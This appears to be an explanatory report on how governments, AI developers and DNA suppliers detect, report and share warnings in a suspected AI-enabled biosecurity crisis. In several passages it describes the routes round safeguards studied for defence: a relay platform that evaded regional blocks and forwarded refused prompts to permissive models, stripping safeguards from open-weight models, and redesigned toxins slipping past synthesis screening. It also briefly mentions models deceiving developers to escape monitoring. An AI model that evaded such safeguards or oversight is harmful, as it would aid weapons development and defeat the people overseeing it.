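# How governments and companies coordinate in an AI-enabled biosecurity crisis

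## What an AI-enabled biosecurity crisis is and why companies matter in it

An AI-enabled biosecurity crisis is an emergency in which investigators know or suspect that artificial intelligence helped someone design, make or release a harmful biological agent, such as a virus or a toxin. Governments have the legal authority to respond, but private companies hold much of what a response would require, including records of what people asked an AI model, records of who ordered which DNA, and the factories that make vaccines and tests. A response therefore depends on governments and companies acting together, probably at short notice and sometimes against a company's commercial interest.

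No one has publicly confirmed an attack of this kind. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (Homeland Security News Wire) states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) starting a biological weapons project on its own, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the scientific literature, found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and researchers then showed that it worked. Planners have to rely on analogies, some closer than others: exercises such as one in Munich, earlier health emergencies, and the 2026 disputes between governments and AI companies.

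Two kinds of AI are relevant to biosecurity. General-purpose models, trained by AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, answer questions, write code and help to plan and troubleshoot work. Biological design tools are specialised models that predict or generate biological sequences and structures. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biology at the US research organisation RAND, said in a RAND podcast (2026) that AI might help a person overcome the technical and practical barriers to acquiring a weapon, get past the controls on materials, or design an agent that does not exist in nature.

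### Three starting points

A government could first learn of a crisis from a test of an AI model, a particular person's behaviour, or sick patients. The companies it would need to call and the time it would have differ in each case.

Suppose a developer or an outside tester discovers that a model gives dangerous biological help. Developers often hire specialists such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio to test for this, as The Irish Times reported in *Artificial intelligence*. At this point there may be no suspect, and nobody is ill. The companies that matter are the developer and any others that offer the model to users. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten its filters or restrict access, and may have time to check the finding first. The developer has far fewer options with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because it can no longer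 enforce any controls after release. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra reports that her team found several open-weight models roughly as capable as the leading models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. The useful time to act is therefore before release, and a government that learns of the problem later has to turn to DNA suppliers and drug makers instead.

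A suspected plot starts with a person, usually one whose intent is unclear. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application that an Anthropic safety filter blocked in May 2026. The proposed research aimed to make chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such research can serve vaccine development, and the application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request had come through an intermediary platform that bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions and passed refused prompts on to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator later regained access under new identities.

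One developer's records would not have been enough to follow that operator. An investigator would also want to know what the other models had answered and whether anyone connected with the project had ordered DNA. If the suspect might already be in a laboratory, investigators have to finish these enquiries within hours or days. They also have to avoid alerting the suspect to the investigation, as an account ban would.

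An epidemic may begin naturally, with a laboratory escape or with a deliberate release, and early cases may not show which. Patients need care whatever the cause, so makers of tests, treatments and vaccines have to start work at once. Investigators look for a culprit at the same time, using the records of DNA suppliers and AI developers, but their work could take far longer. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy group, judges that methods of tracing an attack have improved since the anthrax attacks of 2001 but that the country is still not fully ready to identify who is responsible for the next one, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The role of AI might stay unknown even after an arrest, because someone who ran a downloaded model offline would leave no account records with any developer.

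### Who holds what

| Holder | What it can contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Account records, safeguards, the models themselves | Sight of the laboratory; control over downloaded models |
| Makers of biological design tools | Specialised models and knowledge of how they behave | Often any record of users, where the tool is open-source |
| DNA suppliers | Orders, sequences, customer records | Sight of what a customer does after delivery |
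| Drug and test makers | Production lines and the skill to run them | Early information about the threat |
| Government | Intelligence, legal powers, money | Direct sight of AI use and of most DNA orders |

AI developers are the newcomers in this table. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to uncover conventional weapons programmes by piecing together recovered hardware and public sources. A model provider can now sometimes see the work in progress, and the company makes the same claim for biology. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company counted about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning activity in one 30-day period.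 Anthropic could not tell how many of them, if any, had a harmful purpose.

A developer can also act on what it sees. Anthropic's 2026 risk report lists real-time filters, later review of stored activity, access controls and protection of the model files against theft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that the public does not get. But the strongest step a developer can take alone is to close an account. It cannot search a building or compel another company to hand over records.

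Makers of biological design tools have much less control. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools it examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Many of these have no customer list to check and no server to shut down. Precautions taken in training may not last either. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on 110 such viruses, though the retrained model was only modestly good at the task they tested it on.

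DNA suppliers turn digital designs into physical molecules. That is why a lot of policy focuses on synthesis screening, in which suppliers check both the order and the customer before making anything. As benchtop machines spread, screening by suppliers becomes less effective because users can make DNA in their own laboratories.

Governments bring intelligence, money and the power to compel. The main American law for directing private production is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets the government finance expanded production through means such as loans, purchases and purchase commitments. Title VII lets it order assessments of what domestic industry can make and set up voluntary agreements, under which companies coordinate in ways that might otherwise break antitrust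 law, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) recounts that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the Act against COVID-19, giving priority to vaccine-related contracts and financing producers of medical supplies. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the section on voluntary agreements is one of the few that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On 22 October President Trump announced a new use of the Act for fuel production, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, so his administration evidently regards the financing powers as still in force. A bill that a House committee approved in April would extend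 the Act to 2031 but limit Title I orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A dangerous capability in a model would hardly count as a public health emergency before anyone fell ill, so under that bill the president would probably have to declare a national emergency before issuing orders.

### How much AI helps a would-be attacker

The evidence looks very different depending on whether researchers measure answers on a screen or results at a laboratory bench.

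AI models do well on computer-based tests of biology. The best-performing model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chan et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant computer tasks, with a choice of models and extended time. It reports that those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. That is a large effect, but the experiment involved no laboratory work.

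*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on this question. The experiment randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had no protocols and no instruction beyond safety and AI training. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so the results do not depend on how well those filters worked.

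The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In cell culture, the most routine core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, which fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks, using a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps of almost every procedure.

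The trial could not have detected a modest benefit on its main measure, because there were only nine completions across the two groups. But it is strong evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist in two months. Two earlier studies also found no significant advantage over using the internet, though neither involved laboratory work. One was an OpenAI evaluation of GPT-4 with 100 participants, and the other was a RAND exercise in planning attacks.

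*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks and found that the reassuring explanation for the novices' failure, a lack of tacit knowledge, was only part of the reason. Tacit knowledge is the feel for laboratory work that people acquire only by doing it. One task required participants to choose suitable pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and then assemble them by hand. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct pieces, and only 12 of those succeeded, which suggested that the manual work was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their final attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, and among them the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%.

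Much of the failure, then, may have come from bad advice, and advice improves with each generation of models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they infer that a new trial could show a larger benefit. The inference seems reasonable, but it rests on the quality of the models' answers, not on a new laboratory trial with novices. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. They work at SecureBio, which tests models for AI companies, and they draw on their own years of laboratory experience rather than a controlled comparison.

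Automation could also reduce how much laboratory work depends on manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that led a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. People had built and configured the laboratory, and they prepared the reagents and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no cells or animals, and Turner cautions that they do not show that a novice could do dangerous work there.

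Design has advanced faster than most of this. Researchers used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. A virus would need much more to cause a human epidemic, including the ability to spread between people and to evade their immunity. A new sequence does not by itself provide either ability.

Novices may be the wrong people to study. The five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 all involved working scientists, and their subjects included bird flu, toxins and the virus family that includes smallpox. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, Anthropic's model, over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked the researcher from using its more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Chan and colleagues suggest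 that people with some university training may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask sharper questions and can recognise a bad answer. An organised group can also pool skills that a lone novice lacks. No trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues' has measured how much AI helps trained people or organised groups.

The cases prove less than the headlines implied. According to the CBS News article *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic said it could not assert that the scientists intended harm, and that its evidence of capability "cannot concretely demonstrate" any future use in weapons. Anthropic also withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and the specific techniques, for understandable reasons, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation of the evidence.

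Better testing will only partly close these gaps. A tester can let a model attack a simulated computer network, but Guerra said in a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times that nobody can run a study in which a participant builds a biological weapon. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in the same article that scientists do not agree on how much risk AI adds in biology. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, expected AI's abilities in biology to cause the kind of alarm that its hacking abilities had caused earlier in 2026, and said a large-scale biological weapons incident was also possible within the next year. A government that receives a developer's warning would have to decide what to do while experts still disagree, and much of the evidence would belong to the company that gave the warning.

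## How AI developers and DNA suppliers detect and report a threat

A company would usually get its first sign of a biological threat from software that flags a conversation or a DNA order. Employees then decide whether the threat is real, whether to cut the customer off and whether to tell the authorities. United States law mostly leaves the decision to tell the authorities to the company.

### Inside an AI developer

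AI developers look for misuse both in single requests and in the behaviour of whole accounts. A safety classifier, a smaller AI model, checks requests and answers as they pass through. Account monitoring covers a longer period and can reveal a pattern that no single message would. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post about violence in general, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares material with a database of known items. OpenAI also acts on reports from users and outsiders, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists tips from intelligence partners and public sources.

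Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff train one set of classifiers. They write rules that separate permitted biology from restricted biology, then produce training examples from those rules. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 as restricted, Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, answers instead. Anthropic deliberately makes the restricted category too broad, so the classifiers also flag some requests that are very probably harmless.

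When Fable 5 launched, the classifier stopped almost every question about biology. Anthropic then rewrote the rules, and in August 2026 it reported that the new version triggered about 85% less often in the company's tests. If the new rules are sound, most of the earlier alarms came from questions that were safe to answer, such as what a laboratory result means or how a symptom arises.

A high rate of false alarms is hard to avoid because real plots are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that users hold 10 million conversations about biology and that ten of them involve a real plot. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers would read roughly 1,100 flagged conversations for each plot they found. A government that received every flag would learn very little from them, so company staff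 have to sort them first.

At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or conclude that the user may commit violence. A small number of cases then go to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. Google DeepMind has a similar team, whose head, Dawn Bloxwich, told the Financial Times that the same information can be used to make a weapon or a vaccine. At Anthropic, investigators work out what the user was doing and how, and then try to identify them.

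The chikungunya case shows how much human review can add. Anthropic's classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the grant application, but reviewers kept investigating because the application involved both worrying research and a military institute. According to Anthropic, they found a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian and military institutions.

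In other cases the classifiers did not flag the work. One customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the work had plausible protective uses. They also did little to stop two researchers working on toxins. Anthropic had built its classifier to prevent novices from getting help with known weapons capable of catastrophe, and these researchers were designing new compounds that might become medicines or poisons.

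One of the two had asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. A filter that checks one message at a time could easily miss the significance of such a request, but a reviewer who could see the whole account might notice it. The request wouldn't prove a harmful purpose, since scientists also keep unpublished work confidential. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the judgement "an incredibly nuanced situation" in remarks to The New York Times quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Anthropic now argues that a classifier cannot determine users' intent in advanced biology, and that developers also need to know who their users are, where they work and what they did earlier.

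#### Closing the account and keeping the records

When OpenAI finds a serious violation, it aims to disable the account at once, ban the user's other accounts and block new ones. The user can appeal. Anthropic also bans accounts, sometimes on grounds that are easier to prove than a plan to build a weapon. For example, it banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service.

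A ban may do little to stop a determined operator. The people behind the chikungunya platform returned within days. In the smallpox-family case, the account belonged to a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so an investigator could not have learned from its registration details who wrote the application.

Companies also ban people by mistake. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans for all kinds of violations and reversed about 1,700, or roughly 3% of the appeals. The true error rate could be higher or lower, since some wrongly banned users never appeal and the company judges its own decisions.

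Investigators may later need the conversations themselves, but even a warrant cannot recover them if nobody stored them. Some business services promise zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep the content after answering. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its customers were asking, and those customers kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans.

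A US agency can require a communications provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while it seeks a warrant or other legal order. This power comes from section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, the main federal law on the privacy of stored messages. OpenAI's April post and Anthropic's description of its threat team cover detection, review and bans, but neither commits the company to preserving a banned user's conversations before an agency asks. In a fast investigation, an agency would be wise to send the preservation request before it finishes drafting the warrant application.

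#### Telling the authorities

OpenAI's public commitment to refer threats to law enforcement has become firmer. In August 2025, Noor Al-Sibai reported for Futurism, the company wrote that it "may refer" a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. By April 2026, it said that it notifies law enforcement when conversations show an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It also says that a user need not have named a target, a method and a time. OpenAI has not published a deadline for making a referral or named the agency that would receive a biological case.

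Anthropic is less specific and says only that it shares what it learns with governments "when relevant". In its account of the five biological cases, it says it told government authorities about the chikungunya platform and warned the other AI companies affected. For the other four cases, it describes bans and improvements to its safeguards but does not say whether it contacted any government.

A Wall Street Journal investigation published in July 2026 found that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, according to Pearl's (2026) summary, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that experts who reviewed conversations judged some of the answers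 accurate and simple enough for a person with high-school biology to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the incidents to the authorities, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The company had no legal duty to report them.

Many of those users may have been curious or testing the model. The newspaper could not tell which were serious, according to Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian account of the investigation. But one user reportedly received detailed instructions for a poison and then referred to an intention to kill their parents. That sounds very close to the risk that OpenAI now promises to report. Some published summaries date the conversations to the summer of 2025 and others to early 2026, so they do not show whether OpenAI broke the commitment it made in April. OpenAI told the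 newspaper that it had since significantly strengthened its safety measures.

The word "imminent" is a particular problem in biology. Someone who threatens to shoot people tomorrow clearly meets the standard, but someone who spends three months planning experiments probably does not. An early warning would be far more useful in the second case, because investigators could act before anything dangerous existed. OpenAI's flexible criteria might allow an earlier referral, but the company has not published an example involving biology.

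### Inside a DNA supplier

A DNA supplier has some advantages over an AI developer. It knows exactly which molecule the customer wants, it has a delivery address, and it can look into the order before sending anything. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use, and then decide whether to make the DNA.

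Many DNA suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members follow a common screening protocol. The protocol draws on US government guidance, but both the guidance and membership are voluntary. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes US policy as moving from voluntary practice towards legislation.

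Most matches have innocent explanations. A vaccine laboratory may need a gene from the virus it is studying. Dangerous organisms also share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so a sequence can match a pathogen's genome without containing anything that makes the pathogen dangerous. The software can't resolve these cases by itself, and Gammack admits that deciding whether a customer has a legitimate reason is sometimes subjective. He wants standards that an outside auditor could check. Without them, two careful suppliers could reach opposite decisions about the same researcher.

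Gammack's account ends with the decision to make the DNA or refuse, before any report to the authorities. In its 2023 guidance, the US Department of Health and Human Services advises suppliers to contact the FBI when they cannot resolve their concerns about an order. Refusing an order without reporting it protects the supplier, but the customer can still try another company, which may not know about the refusal unless suppliers share warnings.

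#### Split orders

A customer might also divide a worrying design into parts that look harmless on their own. If one supplier receives all the orders, it could compare each new order with the customer's earlier ones, provided that it keeps good records and its software checks for combinations. If the customer uses several suppliers, none of them can see the whole design. Orders can also be split without any intent to deceive, because laboratories routinely assemble long stretches of DNA from shorter pieces and have ordinary reasons to use different suppliers. Suppliers would therefore need to ask the customer about an unusual combination of orders before anyone treated it as evidence of a plot.

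#### Sequences unlike known pathogens

Software that searches for resemblance works well when an order contains something close to a known threat, but less well on proteins that AI has redesigned. A protein's function depends largely on the shape into which its chain of amino acids folds, and quite different chains can fold into similar shapes. Chan and colleagues give two harmless examples. AI-designed versions of lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down bacterial cell walls, worked about as well as natural ones even though some shared only 31% of their sequence with any natural counterpart. Another model produced a working fluorescent protein that was 58% identical to its closest known relative.

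The same method could in principle disguise a toxin. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes how Microsoft researchers and their partners tested whether screening software would detect the disguise. They used AI design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, including toxins and parts of viruses, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs recognised the original proteins well but did not reliably detect the redesigned ones.

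The team handled the finding much as computer security researchers handle a newly discovered software flaw. It told the US government and the makers of the screening programs before telling the public. It then worked with the makers and DNA suppliers on a repair, and suppliers could install the improved software before the paper appeared in October 2025. After the repair, the programs detected on average 97% of the redesigned sequences that the researchers considered most likely to keep their harmful function.

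That is a large improvement, and it shows that competing companies can fix a shared weakness quietly. The remaining 3% is harder to interpret because the researchers, for good reason, made none of the proteins and relied on computer predictions to judge which designs might work. Some of the missed designs could be useless, and some designs ranked as unlikely to work could be dangerous. A single protein is also a long way from a virus that can cause an epidemic. The repair only helps at suppliers that screen orders.

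Attackers' tools are improving as well. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark on which every AI agent tested beat the median human expert on a group of computer tasks that included evading synthesis screening. Gammack argues that future screening software should predict what a sequence does and take account of who is ordering it. Predicting function is scientifically difficult. If suppliers make the software more sensitive before the predictions become accurate, they will delay more legitimate orders, and staff will have to investigate more matches by hand.

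### What a US company may disclose

A developer that wants to warn the authorities has to consider its users' privacy. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer communications or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. The exceptions include the customer's consent, protection of the company's rights or property, and emergencies.

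Under the emergency exception, a provider may give a government body communications relating to an emergency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. A parallel provision covers account records. The provider does not need a warrant, and its belief can be mistaken as long as it is honest. The exception does not require a company to report a danger it sees.

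It is debatable whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. Congress wrote it for e-mail between people and for data that customers stored on someone else's computer. If a court ruled that it did not apply, a developer could disclose conversations more freely, subject to its contracts and other privacy law. For now, company lawyers have good reason to assume that the Act does apply, because it lets customers sue over unlawful disclosure.

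The developers' policies follow the emergency exception fairly closely. OpenAI (2024) allowed disclosure without legal process if the company believed in good faith that an emergency threatened death or serious physical injury. Anthropic normally requires a valid subpoena, warrant or similar order, but makes an exception for an emergency that may cause "imminent physical harm or death". The Act's current wording requires that disclosure cannot wait, but not that the danger is imminent. Both standards should cover a suspect who already has a dangerous agent in a laboratory, but they might not cover a worrying grant application.

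In July 2026, Anthropic revised its privacy policy to give itself more discretion to share consumer users' personal data. The policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, deal with illegal activity or enforce its terms. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company's good faith has replaced a warrant. A privacy policy cannot override the Stored Communications Act, although a company might argue that users consented to disclosure when they accepted the policy. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) limits the changes to consumer plans and excludes business and developer accounts. The chikungunya platform's customers had reached Claude partly through business services, so the new clause would not have settled what Anthropic could disclose about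 them.

Investigators can also request data themselves, but a request takes preparation. OpenAI's policy requires a government request to identify the user's account unambiguously and state the period it covers (OpenAI, 2025). An agency that knows a suspect's name but not the account might need the company's help to write a valid request. To get data from OpenAI's Irish company, agencies outside Ireland generally have to use diplomatic or other government-to-government channels, which are rarely quick, though OpenAI may accept some foreign orders directly. Anthropic tells users when a government requests their data, with some exceptions, so investigators who want to keep an enquiry secret should obtain a court order that forbids the company to tell the user.

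DNA suppliers probably face fewer obstacles under this Act, because a DNA order is a purchase from the supplier, not a message it carries for someone else. Their confidentiality agreements with customers may be the greater concern. Suppliers could reduce this problem with terms of sale that let them report suspicious orders.

### What a company must disclose

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find to a national clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Anthropic sent it 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025. According to Herald Business, no federal law similarly requires companies to report users who seek help with biological weapons.

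The nearest equivalents are newer laws on AI incidents: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law covers companies that train the largest general-purpose models.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Start date |
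|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, general rule | A "critical safety incident" involving one of the developer's frontier models | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53, urgent rule | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency | 24 hours after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
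| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident, defined much as in California | New York State, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |

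A developer has to meet California's reporting deadlines only if the event counts as a critical safety incident. The deadlines come from the text of the law in CounselStack, a legal database, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes them the same way.

SB 53 lists four kinds of incident: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of its model, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Under the law, catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, if that help could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

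That list does not include suspicious users. If a person asks for help with a weapon, the model refuses and the developer closes the account, the safeguards have worked and the developer has nothing to report. If the model instead gives detailed help and an employee notices a week later, before anyone has fallen ill, police would want to hear about it. But no harm has yet resulted, so on a plain reading of the law there is still no incident. ZwillGen, a US law firm, summarises the definition more broadly, as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control. A cautious developer might report on that basis, though the wording of the law gives it a reasonable argument for waiting.

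The 24-hour rule speeds up only the reporting of events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it does not solve this problem. It could still help after an outbreak starts. A developer that traced the first cases to its own model's advice would have to alert an appropriate authority within a day, and investigators might then find the person responsible before a second release.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. These assessments could alert the government to a dangerous capability before the public has access to it, but they would not identify a user who is already trying to exploit one.

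New York's law gives developers less time than California's general rule, but its definition of an incident creates much the same gap. The EU's definition is wider in one respect, since a single death or serious harm to one person's health can qualify, even if the AI system contributed only indirectly. The EU duty might therefore cover a poisoning that California's law would not. A voluntary EU code of practice gives the companies that sign it ten days to make an initial report of a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, but both reports come only after someone has been harmed.

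These three laws regulate the developers of large AI models, so none of them covers an ordinary DNA supplier. In the United States, a supplier that refuses a suspicious order has no general federal duty to tell anyone. It might have obligations in particular cases, for example under export controls, but those controls govern the movement of restricted goods and would not result in a report of every refused order.

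A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 would require developers of advanced AI models to report security incidents involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to DonanımHaber's *Wall Street Journal*, a Turkish account of the ChatGPT investigation. How much this would help before an attack depends on whether "incident" includes a user's attempt to get help with one, or only a failure of the model or its safeguards.

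A law that covered suspicious users would need a carefully chosen reporting threshold. Even in Anthropic's 30-day review, which covered only activity associated with adversarial state institutions, most of the roughly 35 research efforts were ordinary civilian science. If developers had to report every such project, they would send the government the names of many innocent scientists and give sophisticated users another reason to move to models that nobody monitors. A duty that began only when a user stated an intention to kill would miss the working scientists in Anthropic's cases, none of whom is known to have stated one. A duty to report credible evidence of a dangerous project, even when harm is not imminent, would better fit the slow pace of biological work. Reviewers would still need records and biological expertise to decide what counts as credible.

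## Agreements for sharing sensitive information

As in the chikungunya case, one company's records may not be enough to judge a warning, because other AI developers and DNA suppliers may hold the rest of the evidence.

An August 2026 RAND report, with Steph Guerra as RAND's lead author, addresses this problem and sets out nine measures against AI-enabled attacks. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises the reasoning. Someone who tries several AI models, approaches several DNA suppliers and buys materials from separate vendors leaves signals that look ambiguous individually. Analysts may recognise a pattern if they examine the signals together, but this requires central infrastructure that no single organisation can provide. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) highlights the report's call for cooperation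 across industries.

RAND expects limits on information and materials to stop some individuals with few resources. A well-funded group may get around each limit separately, so detecting the pattern across its attempts matters more against such a group.

### Why combined warnings carry more weight

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much combining can add. Suppose the odds that a given customer is planning an attack are one in a million. An AI developer, a DNA supplier and an equipment vendor each flag that customer, and each flag is 30 times likelier to appear for an attacker than for an innocent person. Suppose also that the flags are independent, meaning that among attackers and innocent customers alike, one flag makes another no likelier. Bayes' rule then lets an analyst multiply the starting odds by 30 for each flag:

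1/1,000,000 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 0.027

Odds of 0.027 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.027 ÷ 1.027, or about 2.6%. The chance would be about one in 33,000 after one flag, one in 1,100 after two, and one in 38 after three. No company acting alone would have much reason to call the police, but an investigator who saw all three flags could justify some discreet enquiries. An arrest would be harder to justify, because 37 out of 38 such customers would be innocent.

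Real flags are often dependent. A vaccine researcher might ask an AI model about a dangerous virus, order one of its genes and buy containment equipment, all for the same harmless project. Suppose that, once the first flag appears, each of the others is only three times as likely for an attacker as for anyone else. The multiplier then falls from 27,000 to 30 × 3 × 3 = 270, and the probability falls to about 0.027%, or one in 3,700, roughly a hundredth of the earlier figure.

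Sharing warnings can make one depend on another. If the DNA supplier flags the customer only because the AI developer sent a warning, the second flag adds no evidence, and the chance stays at one in 33,000. An analyst who doesn't know what prompted the second flag might still count it as confirmation. Senders should therefore note in every shared warning what prompted it and whether they had already heard about the customer from someone else.

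### What an agreement has to settle

Companies that want to exchange warnings have to decide what to share. A biosecurity agreement might cover a refused DNA order and the reason for the refusal, a way to get past an AI model's filters, a sign that a model has a new dangerous ability, or details that identify a suspicious customer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that if the scope is vague, participants may receive too much material of little value, and a warning may never reach the person who most needs it because nobody has the job of receiving it.

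Different information should go to different recipients. An engineer repairing an AI model's safety filter needs the prompt that got past it but not the user's name. An FBI agent may need the name, and a DNA supplier may need to know only that an order should be checked more closely. The agreement should also limit what each recipient may do with the information. Otherwise, a developer could use a rival's safety findings to improve its own products, or a regulator could use a company's voluntary warning to fine it.

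The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from the reporting duties imposed by laws such as California's. It argues that companies will limit what they share if joining a sharing scheme automatically triggers those duties. The Forum has an interest in making this argument because its members would bear the duties, but the incentive is real. An agreement could let companies share early concerns freely without changing their legal obligations.

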